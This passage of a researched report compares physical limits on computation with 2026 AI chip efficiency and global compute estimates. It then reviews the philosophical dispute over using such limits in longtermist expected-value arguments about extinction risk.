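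For chips, it divides the Landauer limit of 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule by ten erasures per operation and compares the result with today's figure of about 10^13 operations per joule. For production, it supposes that AI's share of electricity could rise a hundredfold, that solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold, and that collecting all the Sun's light would multiply the supply by another billion.

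Forethought estimates that the total room for growth is 12 orders of magnitude from software alone, 18 with better chips added, 23 with more chips powered from Earth, and 32 with the Sun's full output. It calls this a rough research note and says that all the limits might be higher. The estimates set human constraints aside, and Forethought warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before these limits. The totals therefore describe how far AI could go and don't predict when or whether it will get there.

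Some of these limits are much more usable than others. The two orders of magnitude for present chip methods come from Epoch AI's detailed model of silicon. The six for all chips would require nearly ideal hardware, because ten erasures per operation is close to the logical minimum for 8-bit numbers. An ordinary digital multiplier uses 512 erasures, which reduces the six to about five, or to three or four if each bit also needs ten to a hundred times the minimum energy to withstand noise. The software figure is the least certain. If GPT-6 turned out far more capable than a person, some of its extra computation would have gone into that ability, so not all of the gap of five orders of magnitude would be waste. More than half of the 12 orders of magnitude come from a judgement about how much better than the brain a learning system could be.

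Even so, Forethought's numbers can inform a forecast in a way that Lloyd's can't, because they show which technology would have to improve and readers can replace any input they doubt.

### Matrioshka brains in popular accounts

Popular writers usually quote the figure without the calculation behind it. Metavert's *Matrioshka Brain*, a page on a technology website, puts such a machine at 10^47 operations per second without citing a source. The number matches the Landauer ceiling for the Sun's output at 300 kelvin, but the page doesn't state the temperature or explain that these operations are bit erasures, equivalent to only about 10^43 floating-point operations per second. It also calls the machine the theoretical upper bound for a star, although colder shells or reversible computers could do more.

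The comparison with people is wrong by a larger factor. According to Metavert's page, the machine has about 10^30 times the capacity of all human brains combined. Eight billion brains at 10^15 operations per second perform 8 × 10^24, so a machine performing 10^47 has about 10^22 times their capacity. Dividing 10^47 by 10^17, Bostrom's figure for a single brain, gives 10^30.

Other accounts leave out the engineering. Boing Boing's *A computer the size of a star would nest Dyson spheres* gives no figures for computing power and describes the innermost shell as running at nearly the temperature of the star. Big Think's *Why create a Matrioshka Brain* describes the inner shells in the same way. Around a star like the Sun, whose surface is at about 5,800 kelvin, these shells would melt.

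Big Think reports that Bradbury expected people to be able to build a Matrioshka brain by 2250, using most of the silicon in Venus, if the trends of about 2000 continued. Like Lloyd's remark about 250 years of Moore's law, this forecast extends a trend over centuries without evidence that it will last. Metavert's page gives no date. It calls today's data centres early steps on a path that, "extrapolated far enough", leads to something like a Matrioshka brain, and describes the remaining gap as one of degree. The Sun's power output is more than 100 quadrillion times what a one-gigawatt data centre uses.

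Some writers treat Bremermann's limit similarly. Hard Prompts' *What physical limits exist on thought itself?*, which compares answers from eight AI models, reports that brains operate more than 30 orders of magnitude below the limit and calls this "vast headroom". The arithmetic is right, but only a machine that converts its own atoms into energy could use most of that headroom. A forum post, *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, applies the limit to a volume of space, although Bremermann derived it for a mass. It also says the best chip clusters are "not quite at this limit yet", when they are more than 30 orders of magnitude below it per kilogram.

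### Company heads and the power of the Sun

Since 2025, the heads of AI companies have also talked about computing on the scale of a star. Grist reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, guessed on a podcast that year that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time". According to The Daily Grail's *Future Slop*, a hostile account of the same conversation, he also suggested that people might need to build a Dyson sphere around the solar system. Altman gave no date or calculation for either idea.

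In February 2026, when Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over his AI company xAI, he wrote to employees about launching a million satellites as orbital data centres. Universe Today quotes him as calling this "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all of its star's power. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX used the same words in its application to the US communications regulator.

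According to Telecompetitor, Musk envisaged satellites that provide 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, with launches adding 100 gigawatts a year and eventually a terawatt a year. At a terawatt a year, matching the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts would take 380 trillion years. If total capacity instead started at one terawatt and doubled every year, it would match the Sun's output in about 48 years, but at 100 kilowatts per ton the satellites would weigh nearly two thirds as much as the Earth. Launches in the final year would have to carry about 26 times the mass of the Moon.

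The Sun's power therefore doesn't support the near-term plan, which depends on rockets, radiators, repairs and prices. Fortune cites a Deutsche Bank note that said the challenges of orbital data centres are more about engineering than physics. This favours the plan's feasibility, but it also means physics can't settle whether or when orbital data centres will pay off.

Musk and Altman disagree about how soon orbital data centres will make sense. In early February 2026, Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 30 months (Harvey, 2026, *In 30 Months, the Cheapest Place for AI Will Be Space*), a forecast that can be checked against prices in August 2028. He also told an interviewer that SpaceX would launch more AI capacity than everything on Earth combined "if some of my predictions come true", according to Fortune. Altman called orbital data centres "ridiculous" in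 the current landscape but expected them to make sense someday, according to Fox Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'*. He cited launch costs and the difficulty of repairing chips in space, and Gizmodo quotes his prediction that orbital data centres won't matter at scale this decade.

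## How far computers have come by 2026

Whether companies put their next data centres in orbit or on the ground, the chips inside will fall far short of the physical limits. One of the leading AI chips of 2026 is NVIDIA's Rubin GPU. In a June datasheet, NVIDIA rates it at 3.5 × 10^16 4-bit floating-point operations per second. (A higher figure, 5 × 10^16, applies when the chip can skip some of the numbers.) Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts its power rating at 2,300 watts, up from 1,800. That gives

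(3.5 × 10^16) ÷ 2,300 ≈ 1.5 × 10^13 operations per joule.

### One chip against the limits

Comparing this figure with Landauer's limit requires assuming how many bits the chip erases in each operation. A 4-bit operation erases at least four bits. Real circuits erase more, because each operation switches many transistors and each switch can lose a bit. Ho and colleagues allow for 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation, and the table is based on one erasure per switch.

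| Ceiling | 4-bit operations per joule | Multiple of the Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional silicon, central estimate by Ho and colleagues | 4.7 × 10^15 | 300 |
| Landauer's limit, 3,000 erasures per operation | 1.2 × 10^17 | 8,000 |
| Landauer's limit, 30 erasures per operation | 1.2 × 10^19 | 800,000 |
| Landauer's limit, 4 erasures per operation | 9 × 10^19 | 6 million |

The Rubin GPU is therefore about four to seven orders of magnitude short of Landauer's limit. The uncertainty is in how many bits the circuit erases per operation, not in the physics. Even with 3,000 erasures per operation, a computer at the limit could do the same work on 0.3 watts.

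Lloyd's bound depends on mass, so the comparison should include the power supply, cooling and network links that a GPU needs to work. According to NVIDIA, a complete rack of 72 Rubin GPUs weighs roughly 4,000 pounds, or 1,800 kilograms. The rack performs 1.4 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second per kilogram. At 300 switches per operation, the middle of the range, that is about 4 × 10^17 bit operations. Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10^50 is 33 orders of magnitude higher, and his figure for matter with its atoms intact is 22 orders higher.

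Counting only the mass of the silicon, a few grams per GPU, would narrow the gap to Lloyd's limit by about four orders of magnitude. But a rack a million times better than today's would still be 27 orders of magnitude below the limit.

### All the world's AI chips

According to the International Energy Agency, data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. At room temperature, Landauer's limit would allow

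(5.5 × 10^10 watts) × (3.5 × 10^20 erasures per joule) ≈ 2 × 10^31 bit erasures per second.

Nobody counts how many bits the world's computers erase, but Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips companies have sold, measured in H100 equivalents. *AI Chip Sales* bases the conversion on 8-bit operations, of which an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 per second. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of them were running. At full speed they would perform 3 × 10^22 operations per second, enough for about 30 million brains at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second each.

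The circuitry for multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so an 8-bit operation takes about four times as many switches as a 4-bit one. At 1,200 switches per operation, the AI chips performed about 4 × 10^25 bit operations per second, which is 1/500,000 of the rate Landauer's limit would allow at 55 gigawatts.

The comparison is a little unfair, because much of that electricity ran ordinary servers, storage and cooling. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a January 2026 estimate that the AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts. At Landauer's limit, all the AI chips in use at the end of 2025 could have run on a total of about 110 kilowatts, so 10 gigawatts is about 100,000 times the minimum. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 227 kilowatts, about twice that minimum, for cooling a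 single rack of Rubin GPUs.

The count of chips goes out of date quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. At that rate, 16 million H100-equivalents would become 29 million by the middle of 2026. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 large sites have a capacity of about 12 million, or 27% of the world's deployed total. This implies a world total of 44 million, though some of those sites are still under construction. The difference between 29 million and 44 million is small compared with a gap of five orders of magnitude.

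### A ceiling for conventional silicon

Ho and colleagues, working at Epoch AI, wanted a limit that present kinds of chips might actually approach. Their model adds up the two main uses of energy in a calculation, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = N × (Q + C × L × V²).

They gave each quantity a range instead of a single value:

- N, the number of switches in a 4-bit operation: 30 to 3,000
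- Q, the energy lost in each switch: 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules
- C, the capacitance of a metre of wire: 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads
- L, the length of wire charged with each switch: 12.5 to 190 nanometres
- V, the supply voltage: 0.1 to 0.6 volts

The low end for N comes from a very lean 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. The high end allows for the control circuits that real chips need. A computer then repeatedly drew values from these ranges and calculated the efficiency each time.

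The middle estimate is the 4.7 × 10^15 in the table, with a typical error of a factor of five either way. That would be a 207-fold improvement on the H100, and Ho and colleagues estimate a 50% chance that progress will stop before then. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. At the recent rate of one doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach the 207-fold improvement in about 21 years, or by the mid-2040s. They would reach the low end of the range in the late 2030s and the high end around 2050.

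At 8-bit precision, the Rubin GPU performs 2.7 times as many operations per joule as the H100, which went on sale four years earlier. That gain almost exactly matches the old trend. At 16-bit precision, the gain is only about 1.2-fold. Much of the recent progress has therefore come from using shorter numbers. Designers have already reached 4 bits, so they can halve the length only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1.

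The ceiling applies to digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and turn most of their switching energy into heat. Other kinds of hardware could exceed it. Ho and colleagues explicitly exclude reversible chips.

### Practical limits

Arithmetic uses a small part of the energy in many calculations. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from main memory uses about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. Memory speed also limits performance. The Rubin GPU's memory supplies 22 terabytes per second, so the chip can run at full speed only if it uses each 4-bit number it fetches about 800 times.

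At the 2026 Hot Chips conference, NVIDIA's speakers said that adding more raw arithmetic to the GPU was no longer enough (ServeTheHome, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). Sales figures fit that view. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A forecast of operations per second would have missed nearly half of the growth in useful capacity.

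Heat limits how closely engineers can pack chips. NVIDIA cools its Rubin racks with water that enters at 45°C, warm enough that outside air can cool it again in many climates without refrigeration. NVIDIA estimates that this saves enough electricity to run up to 10% more racks.

Larger systems are harder to keep reliable, since each rack has 1.3 million components and a large calculation may depend on thousands of racks. ServeTheHome reports that health checks on earlier systems took a whole server out of use for hours, whereas the Rubin GPUs test themselves while they work.

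Buyers have spent more on chips than on the electricity to run them. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues calculate that running it for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity. A chip with the same price and speed that used no electricity would have cut the total by only 9%, leaving aside savings on cooling and buildings. If chips become much cheaper to make, electricity will be a larger share of the cost, and the efficiency ceiling will limit how much computing a given budget can buy.

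Electricity can still limit how many chips a company runs, whatever the price. Supermicro allows 5 megawatts for 1,152 Rubin GPUs, or 4.3 kilowatts each, nearly double the chip's reported power rating. That agrees with Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips. NVIDIA advertises 40,000 GPUs on 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts each. Its systems shift power to the parts that need it, and capacitors in the racks absorb sudden swings in demand that would otherwise strain the grid.

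### Reversible chips

Conventional logic loses the energy stored in its circuits each time it switches. The London startup Vaire Computing has made a test chip, Ice River, that recovers some of it. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* compares the chip to a pendulum, because energy swings into the logic and back out again. The power supply that drives the swing is also on the chip, which matters because recovering energy from the logic is no use if the power supply then wastes it.

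Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives measured energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, a circuit that adds numbers. A factor above 1 is a net gain. If the factor is a conventional circuit's energy use divided by Ice River's, the adder used 29% less energy and the capacitors, which do no computing, used 44% less. The adder's figure fits the saving of around 30% in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*. Kahn (2025) had reported in May that Vaire said its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations.

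Conventional chips usually improve by a factor of 1.41, or half a doubling, in about 16 months. Ice River also ran at 500 megahertz, less than a third of the H100's clock speed. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the team had concentrated on the power supply and kept the logic simple and unoptimized. Vaire intends its second chip to compete on speed, power and size.

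FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and that reversible chips could in theory be up to 4,000 times as efficient as conventional ones. Going from the measured factor of 1.41 to 4,000 would take more than 11 doublings.

Ice River's energy use is also far above Landauer's limit. A conventional gate uses at least 10^-16 joules per switch, about 35,000 times the minimum for erasing a bit, so a gate that uses 30% less still needs more than 20,000 times the minimum. For now, reversible design is a way to waste less electricity in ordinary circuits.

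### When computing would need all the Earth's sunlight

In their working paper, Laughlin, Adams and their colleagues estimated that in about a century computing would need all the power reaching the Earth. The figures for AI chips show how much that date depends on the assumed growth rate.

The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, enough for 6 × 10^37 bit erasures per second at Landauer's limit. That is 1.5 trillion times the 4 × 10^25 bit operations per second of the AI chips running at the end of 2025, a gap of about 40 doublings. Closing the gap would take a century at one doubling every two and a half years, or about 24 years at the 3.3-fold annual growth that Emberson found.

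With realistic chips, growth would have to slow even sooner. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years while total computing grows 3.3-fold per year, the power needed grows about 2.6-fold per year. At that rate, it would take about 18 years for demand to rise from ten gigawatts to the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This calculation shows only that present growth has to slow before about 2044, not that computing will reach that level.

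The working paper's figure of a century also assumes that the economy can't keep growing without exponentially more computing. That could stop being true long before computing needs all the Earth's sunlight.

According to Centauri Dreams, Laughlin and his colleagues also sketched how an advanced civilization might escape the limit by computing in the dust that blows off an ageing giant star. Tiny devices made from carbon in the dust would form a cloud about 220 times as wide as the Earth's orbit and about as heavy as the Earth. The cloud could process up to 3 × 10^50 bits per second, but the stellar wind would carry it away, so the civilization would have to rebuild it about every 300 years. Laughlin's team wanted to tell astronomers what to look for, and infrared surveys include about 200 objects with roughly the right characteristics.

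### What has predicted computing power

Over periods of 5 to 20 years, forecasters have done best by extending measured trends in efficiency, price and spending, though these trends can change. Energy efficiency doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. A forecast made in 2000 by extending the old trend would have been too high by a factor of about 3 after five years and 60 after twenty. Landauer's limit would have been much less helpful, since in 2000 it implied only that chips could still improve by a factor of more than a million.

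Higher spending and lower prices explain most of the recent growth in computing power from AI chips. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have increased their investment by about 70% per year and that each dollar buys about 30% more computing power every year. Together, these imply growth of 2.2-fold per year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Although this calculation explains past growth, forecasters can use the same two quantities to estimate future growth.

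Growth in computing power will probably become harder to sustain. Investment in AI hardware and data centres is approaching $1 trillion per year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power every year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers use most of those chips, growing at that pace would require spending to more than double every year. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

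Predictions based on engineering limits have a mixed record. In the early 2000s, the semiconductor industry's official roadmap projected that current leaking through idle transistors would account for most of a processor's power use by the end of the decade. Manufacturers then adopted a new transistor shape that leaks far less, and a 2014 study put leakage at under 2% of the energy. The roadmap was right that leakage was a problem but did not predict how soon engineers would solve it.

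The 2016 paper *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* forecast that chips would reach Landauer's limit in 15 to 60 years, or between 2031 and 2076. The Rubin GPU is still 13 to 22 doublings in energy efficiency short of the limit, depending on how many bits each operation erases. At the recent rate, those doublings would take 35 to 60 years. Chips won't reach the limit by 2031, but they could still reach it late in the forecast range if the trend lasts that long.

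None of the fundamental limits discussed here has predicted how much computing power people would have 5 to 20 years later. A limit on voltage came closest. Because of heat, the current through an ideal transistor at room temperature falls by only a factor of ten for every 60-millivolt drop in voltage. Theorists used this to calculate that logic could work with a supply of as little as 36 millivolts. But at that voltage a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings. One analysis cited by Ho and colleagues puts the practical minimum at half a volt, and chips today use about 0.7 volts. A forecaster who expected engineers to reach the theoretical minimum would have been wrong by a factor of about 20 in voltage and nearly 400 in switching energy.

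## The dispute over using these figures to measure what is at stake, 2019 to 2026

Someone forecasting computing power over the next 20 years can ignore the physical limits, but they are harder to dismiss when estimating how much humanity would lose by dying out. Philosophers usually estimate that loss as an expected value, multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding up the results. A future in which a civilization reaches the limits can account for most of that sum even if nobody expects it to happen.

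### How the top of a range decides the average

Suppose that a civilization will one day compute at somewhere between 10^30 and 10^49 operations per second around each star, and that every order of magnitude in between is equally likely. The bottom of the range is a millionth of what the Leicester students calculated for the hardware of 2017. The top is close to Landauer's limit for the Sun's output at 2.7 kelvin. (The example ignores the difference between bit erasures and arithmetic.) The median, with half the probability on each side, is about 3 × 10^39. The mean is much higher. With 2.303 as the natural logarithm of 10, it is

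10^49 ÷ (19 × 2.303) ≈ 2 × 10^47 operations per second.

The highest order of magnitude has a probability of 1 in 19, yet it supplies 90% of the mean. The civilization has a 91% chance of falling short of the mean. If the range ended at Bradbury's 10^42 instead, the median would drop by a factor of about 3,000 and the mean by a factor of 6 million. Raising the bottom of the range to 10^36 would increase the mean by less than half.

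Physics sets the upper limit in this example, but not the probabilities. If each order of magnitude were ten times less likely than the one below it, all of them would contribute equally to the mean, and raising the limit tenfold would increase the mean by only about 5%. So an argument of this kind needs both a correct limit and a reason for the probability it gives to the top of the range.

### The case for counting a vast future

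Longtermists hold that people today should pay particular attention to the far future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, go further and argue that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. They take their estimates of future lives from Newberry:

| Where people live | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
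| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |

None of these numbers comes from a physical limit on computing. For biological people, Newberry starts with about 11 billion on Earth and scales up by the available sunlight and the number of stars. For digital people, he divides 1% of the Sun's output by the 20 watts a human brain uses, which gives enough power for roughly 10^23 people.

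How demanding it is to assume 20 watts per mind depends on how much computation the digital person needs. If a mind needs Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second, the computer must perform 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, about three times what NVIDIA's Rubin GPU achieves with 4-bit numbers. An emulation that needs 10^18 operations per second would require about ten times the highest efficiency that Ho and colleagues expect conventional silicon to reach. Bostrom's 2003 figures imply a similar amount of power per person, with 10^25 simulated people sharing about 10^26 watts, or 10 watts each.

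Greaves and MacAskill argue that even small chances of the larger futures greatly raise the expected number of lives. A 0.01% chance that biological people fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives, whereas a 50% chance of imminent extinction only halves the total. They then use much smaller numbers, so that the argument doesn't rest on speculative scenarios alone. Their main estimate is 10^24 lives, which a 0.1% chance of the biological Solar System scenario would provide. Their low estimate is 10^18. They also give a "restricted" estimate of 10^14, which they reach by assuming that nobody will ever settle space or create digital people. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, a 0.1% chance of humanity lasting a billion years on Earth is enough to produce the restricted estimate.

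They estimate how much spending $100 would reduce each of three risks and multiply the reduction by the expected number of future lives. They compare the result with insecticide-treated bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. The last column gives the expected future population at which each option would save only as many lives per $100 as bednets.

| $100 spent on | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 | Equals bednets at |
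|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 lives | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 8 × 10^16 lives |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| Making AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 × 10^10 |

On the restricted estimate, only spending on AI risk still saves more lives per dollar than bednets. That result depends on the judgements that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates. If both percentages were 0.001%, $100 would save only 0.001 lives on the restricted estimate, fewer than bednets would. They consider that combination unreasonable but accept that the issue is contentious.

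Even if these comparisons are right, they apply to the next dollar spent and don't settle how much society should spend in total. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure that their thesis would still hold if a tenth of the world's output already went to the best projects for the far future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney compare the minimal view that the standard arguments establish with a more expansive one, and reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

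### Objections to the size of the number

Newberry's expected totals are hard to reconcile with his scenarios. The scenario in which biological people fill the Milky Way contains 10^36 lives, so his headline figure of 10^30 would require the chance of that scenario to be at most one in a million. Yet he writes that it would seem overconfident to believe humanity will never expand beyond the Solar System.

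He also gives a total of 10^28 for "an extremely conservative reader", who gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further. Multiplying that chance by 10^27 lives gives 10^23, so the stated total is about five orders of magnitude too high. This reader also expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to support digital people, who use resources a billion times more efficiently, but that adds only a thousandth to the total. The corrected total still exceeds Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate, so their conclusions for that estimate would hold.

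The philosopher David Thorstad raises a broader objection in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He points out that these tables show how many people a region could hold rather than how many will live there. Birth rates have fallen below two children per woman in most rich countries, and demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then decline. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

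If there were 30 billion future lives, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.03 lives by Greaves and MacAskill's method, about as many as $100 spent on bednets. Asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness would be at least thousands of times less effective than bednets.

In a forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord defended carrying capacity as a rough guide that is probably better than extending today's birth rates for millions of years. He agreed that the estimates should include the possibility of a permanent population collapse but said that this would hardly change the expected value. He is right about this, since a 99% chance of 30 billion lives and a 1% chance of 10^24 still average about 10^22.

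Thorstad's demographic argument is also weakest for the lives that depend on computers. He leaves digital people out of it, partly because their numbers might change in different ways. Software has no birth rate, and he suggests that digital populations programmed to value expansion may be far more likely than humans to fill the available room. Anyone who values such populations might then want to protect them even at the expense of future humans, an implication he leaves readers to judge.

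### Objections to its probability

A civilization has to survive for a very long time to reach these totals. In 2013, Bostrom calculated that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would add up to 10^16 lives, so cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^8 lives. Thorstad objects that the 10^16 lives exist only if humanity also survives every later century. To have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting a billion years, humanity must keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century, but many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%.

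If the risk is a constant r per century, humanity can expect to survive another (1 − r)/r centuries, which is four centuries at a risk of 20% and 99 at 1%. The expected number of biological lives in the Milky Way then falls from 10^36 to 4 × 10^25 at 20% and 10^27 at 1%, even if the galaxy is full from the start. The expected number on Earth falls from 10^14 to 4 × 10^10 at 20% and 10^12 at 1%.

Assumptions about future extinction risk can change which cause looks more cost-effective. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie studied a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of an extinction-level biological disaster by 1%. One of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes. Thorstad recalculated it, assuming that the programme lowers the risk only in this century and that total extinction risk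 stays at 20% per century. The cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. With total risk at 1% per century, it was $1,800 to $5,000.

The calculation implies that the more dangerous the world is, the less a single reduction in risk is worth, because the people it saves are likely to die in another disaster soon afterwards. Ord agrees and had made much the same point in his book *The Precipice*.

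He disagrees that the risk should be treated as constant. Bostrom's calculation requires only some chance that later generations make humanity safe for a billion years, not that today's spending does so. Nautiluses have survived for 500 million years, and a 1 in 400 chance of humanity lasting as long would by itself give an expected lifespan above the million years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. Another participant asked why it would be more contentious to assume that the risk stays high, and called this question central to the disagreement.

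The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) puts numbers on Ord's argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He supposes a 10% chance that civilization can ever become almost perfectly safe, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys it before then. Together these assumptions reduce the value of preventing a disaster only a hundredfold, which barely matters if the future might hold 10^52 lives. Thorstad's correction is therefore decisive only for someone who is nearly certain that high risks will persist. Physical limits on computing are no evidence either way, because they have no bearing on how long a civilization will survive.

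### Rerunning a calculation with smaller computers

Uncertainty about survival is also central to a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who first circulated his paper in 2019. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether the far future is so hard to influence predictably that its size stops mattering. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he counts as one unit of value. The value of spending the money on preventing extinction is

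p × ∫ (E + S × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt.

Here p is the increase in humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. E is the value produced on Earth each year, S is the value produced around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. The rate r covers events that would erase the difference the money made, such as a later extinction or the arrival of another civilization that would have replaced humanity anyway.

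Tarsney chose cautious inputs. He assumed that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on it for a thousand years. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, p is 2 × 10^-14. If settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light and 300 million biological people live around each star, preventing extinction beats public health when r is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century. If people stay on Earth, r must be below about one in a million per century.

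He then allowed for uncertainty by assigning what he considered minimum reasonable probabilities:

- 1 in 1,000 that humanity settles other stars
- 1 in 1,000 that r is a millionth per year or less
- 1 in 100 that settlers travel at 80% of the speed of light or faster
- 1 in a million that star-sized computers support simulated people in the numbers Bostrom estimated in 2003

Together, these make preventing extinction worth at least 1.6 × 10^11 units. (Bostrom's 10^25 people per star would be worth 10^21 units a year, but Tarsney used 10^20, so the true result is about ten times higher.)

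Rerunning the model while assuming less computing shows the role that computing plays. The first column of results in the table uses Tarsney's speeds. The second uses Thorstad's proposed speed of 0.5% of the speed of light, which assumes that settlers would spend a thousand years developing each planet before moving on to a star five light-years away.

| People in star-sized computers | Minimum value, Tarsney's speeds | Minimum value, Thorstad's speed |
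|---|---|---|
| As many as Tarsney assumed | 1.6 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^8 |
| Ten orders of magnitude fewer | 64 | 0.06 |
| None | 48 | 0.04 |

Cutting computing by ten orders of magnitude amounts to replacing Bradbury's 10^42 operations per second with 10^32, far below the Leicester students' figure. That would still support 10^14 digital people around each star. But at odds of one in a million, they add only 10^8 to the expected number of people per star, a third as many as the 300 million biological people, so digital lives hardly matter.

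At Tarsney's speeds, leaving out star-scale computers cuts the value of each dollar spent on preventing extinction by a factor of more than two billion, but preventing extinction is still the better choice, by 48 units to one. At Thorstad's speed, it is better by a factor of more than a hundred million with the computers, but without them Tarsney's minimum probabilities are no longer enough to show that it is better. The longtermist conclusion can therefore hold without star-scale computing, but including it lets the conclusion hold despite large errors in other assumptions.

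A higher p would also restore the advantage. Tarsney mentions an estimate that spending $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which would make p about 10^-7 and every number in the table five million times larger.

Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends even less on computers. They could cut their digital populations by ten orders of magnitude, making each smaller than the biological population in the same place, and still keep their three estimates. The ranking of the three risks wouldn't change, since the size of the future population multiplies the value of reducing each risk equally. By their figures, AI safety beats pandemic preparedness by a factor of 5,000 whatever that size is.

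Removing digital lives does affect work meant to make those lives go well. Part of Greaves and MacAskill's case for AI safety is that a badly designed superintelligence could settle the stars with a huge workforce of AIs, whose lives might be good or bad. If such AIs have no experiences, their treatment doesn't matter in itself, and that part of the case covers only the biological people who would live under the superintelligence.

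### Letting tiny probabilities decide

Someone can accept all these numbers and still reject the way longtermists combine them. On Tarsney's minimum assumptions, the chance that $1 million saves a civilization that builds star-sized computers and lasts long enough to use them widely is about 2 × 10^-26. If the computers are not required, the chance that the money secures a long-lived civilization among the stars is only 2 × 10^-20. Tarsney concludes that longtermism passes his test for people who simply maximize expected value. But he worries that it may depend on taking this rule to "fanatical extremes".

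How much this matters depends on how likely the large futures are. Tarsney measures it by the total probability of the best and worst outcomes that a person would have to ignore before changing their choice. If p is 10^-7 and each of the optimistic assumptions is more likely than not, that probability is about 10^-8. An anonymous reviewer thought the probability of star-sized computers or very fast travel might be as low as 10^-1000, which would remove them from the calculation. Tarsney found this overconfident but accepted that the available evidence doesn't indisputably show it to be wrong.

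Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem with a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save nobody. They call this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, and offer two replies.

They first cite work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas on the drawbacks of avoiding such gambles. A series of options can start with a guaranteed benefit, with each later option offering a vastly larger prize at a slightly lower probability. Anyone who prefers the first option to the last must at some point refuse to move to the next one, however large its prize and however small the drop in probability, which also seems unreasonable.

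Their second reply is that the relevant probabilities aren't so small for a whole society. They estimate that spending $1 billion has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. By comparison, people wear helmets to guard against the risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, a risk of about one in a million.

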